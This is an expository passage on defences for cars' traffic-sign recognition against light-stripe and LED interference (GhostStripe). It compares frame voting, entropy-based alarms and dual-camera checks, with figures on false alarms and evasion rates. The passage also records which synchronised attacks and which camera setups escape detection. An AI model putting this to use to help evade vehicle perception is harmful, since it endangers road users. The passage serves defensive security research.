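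Joshi and colleagues combined two cameras, several filters and a vote over five to seven frames. The share of disturbed signs and traffic lights that their system misread fell from 37.4% to 18.2%, and voting, the last step, accounted for 5.4 percentage points of that drop. The vote delays a decision by up to 233 milliseconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 6.5 metres. The team tested only 15 of the disturbances with a real camera and didn't test deceptive LED light, so the results provide little evidence about strobes.

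An alarm can instead treat frequent label changes as possible interference. Guo and colleagues raised an alarm whenever the entropy of the labels over 1.5 seconds exceeded a threshold. A lower threshold catches more interference but causes more false alarms on undisturbed signs. The table shows how often the two synchronised versions of GhostStripe avoided the alarm throughout a drive.

| GhostStripe version | False alarms without interference | Interference that avoided the alarm |
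|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2% | 55.6% |
| First | 1% | 27.8% |
| First | 15% | 4% |
| Second | Below 0.2% | 73.3% |
| Second | 5.3% | 30.3% |
| Second | 19.5% | 13.4% |

If a car passes 20 signs an hour and checks one window for each, a false-alarm rate of 5.3% means about one false alarm an hour, and 0.2% means one every 25 hours. A driver would soon learn to ignore hourly false alarms, but the setting with the lower rate misses most of the synchronised interference. The alarm caught nearly all the unsynchronised stripes, so it should also work against flicker that makes the label keep changing. It can't detect a wrong label that stays constant, so *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* predicts that checks of this kind will have little effect on its infrared attack.

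A second camera with a different exposure time or row delay can reveal a steady error, because the same lamp produces a different pattern in its images. The software then needs a rule for when the cameras disagree. For traffic lights, Baidu's Apollo gives priority to its telephoto camera and keeps the wide-angle one as a backup. A car that did the same for signs would rely on the camera that Guo and colleagues found more vulnerable to stripes. The telephoto camera is more vulnerable because its longer lens spreads the sign over more rows. A system designed for two cameras can also perform worse with only one. When Joshi and colleagues ran theirs that way, its detection score fell by 18.3%.
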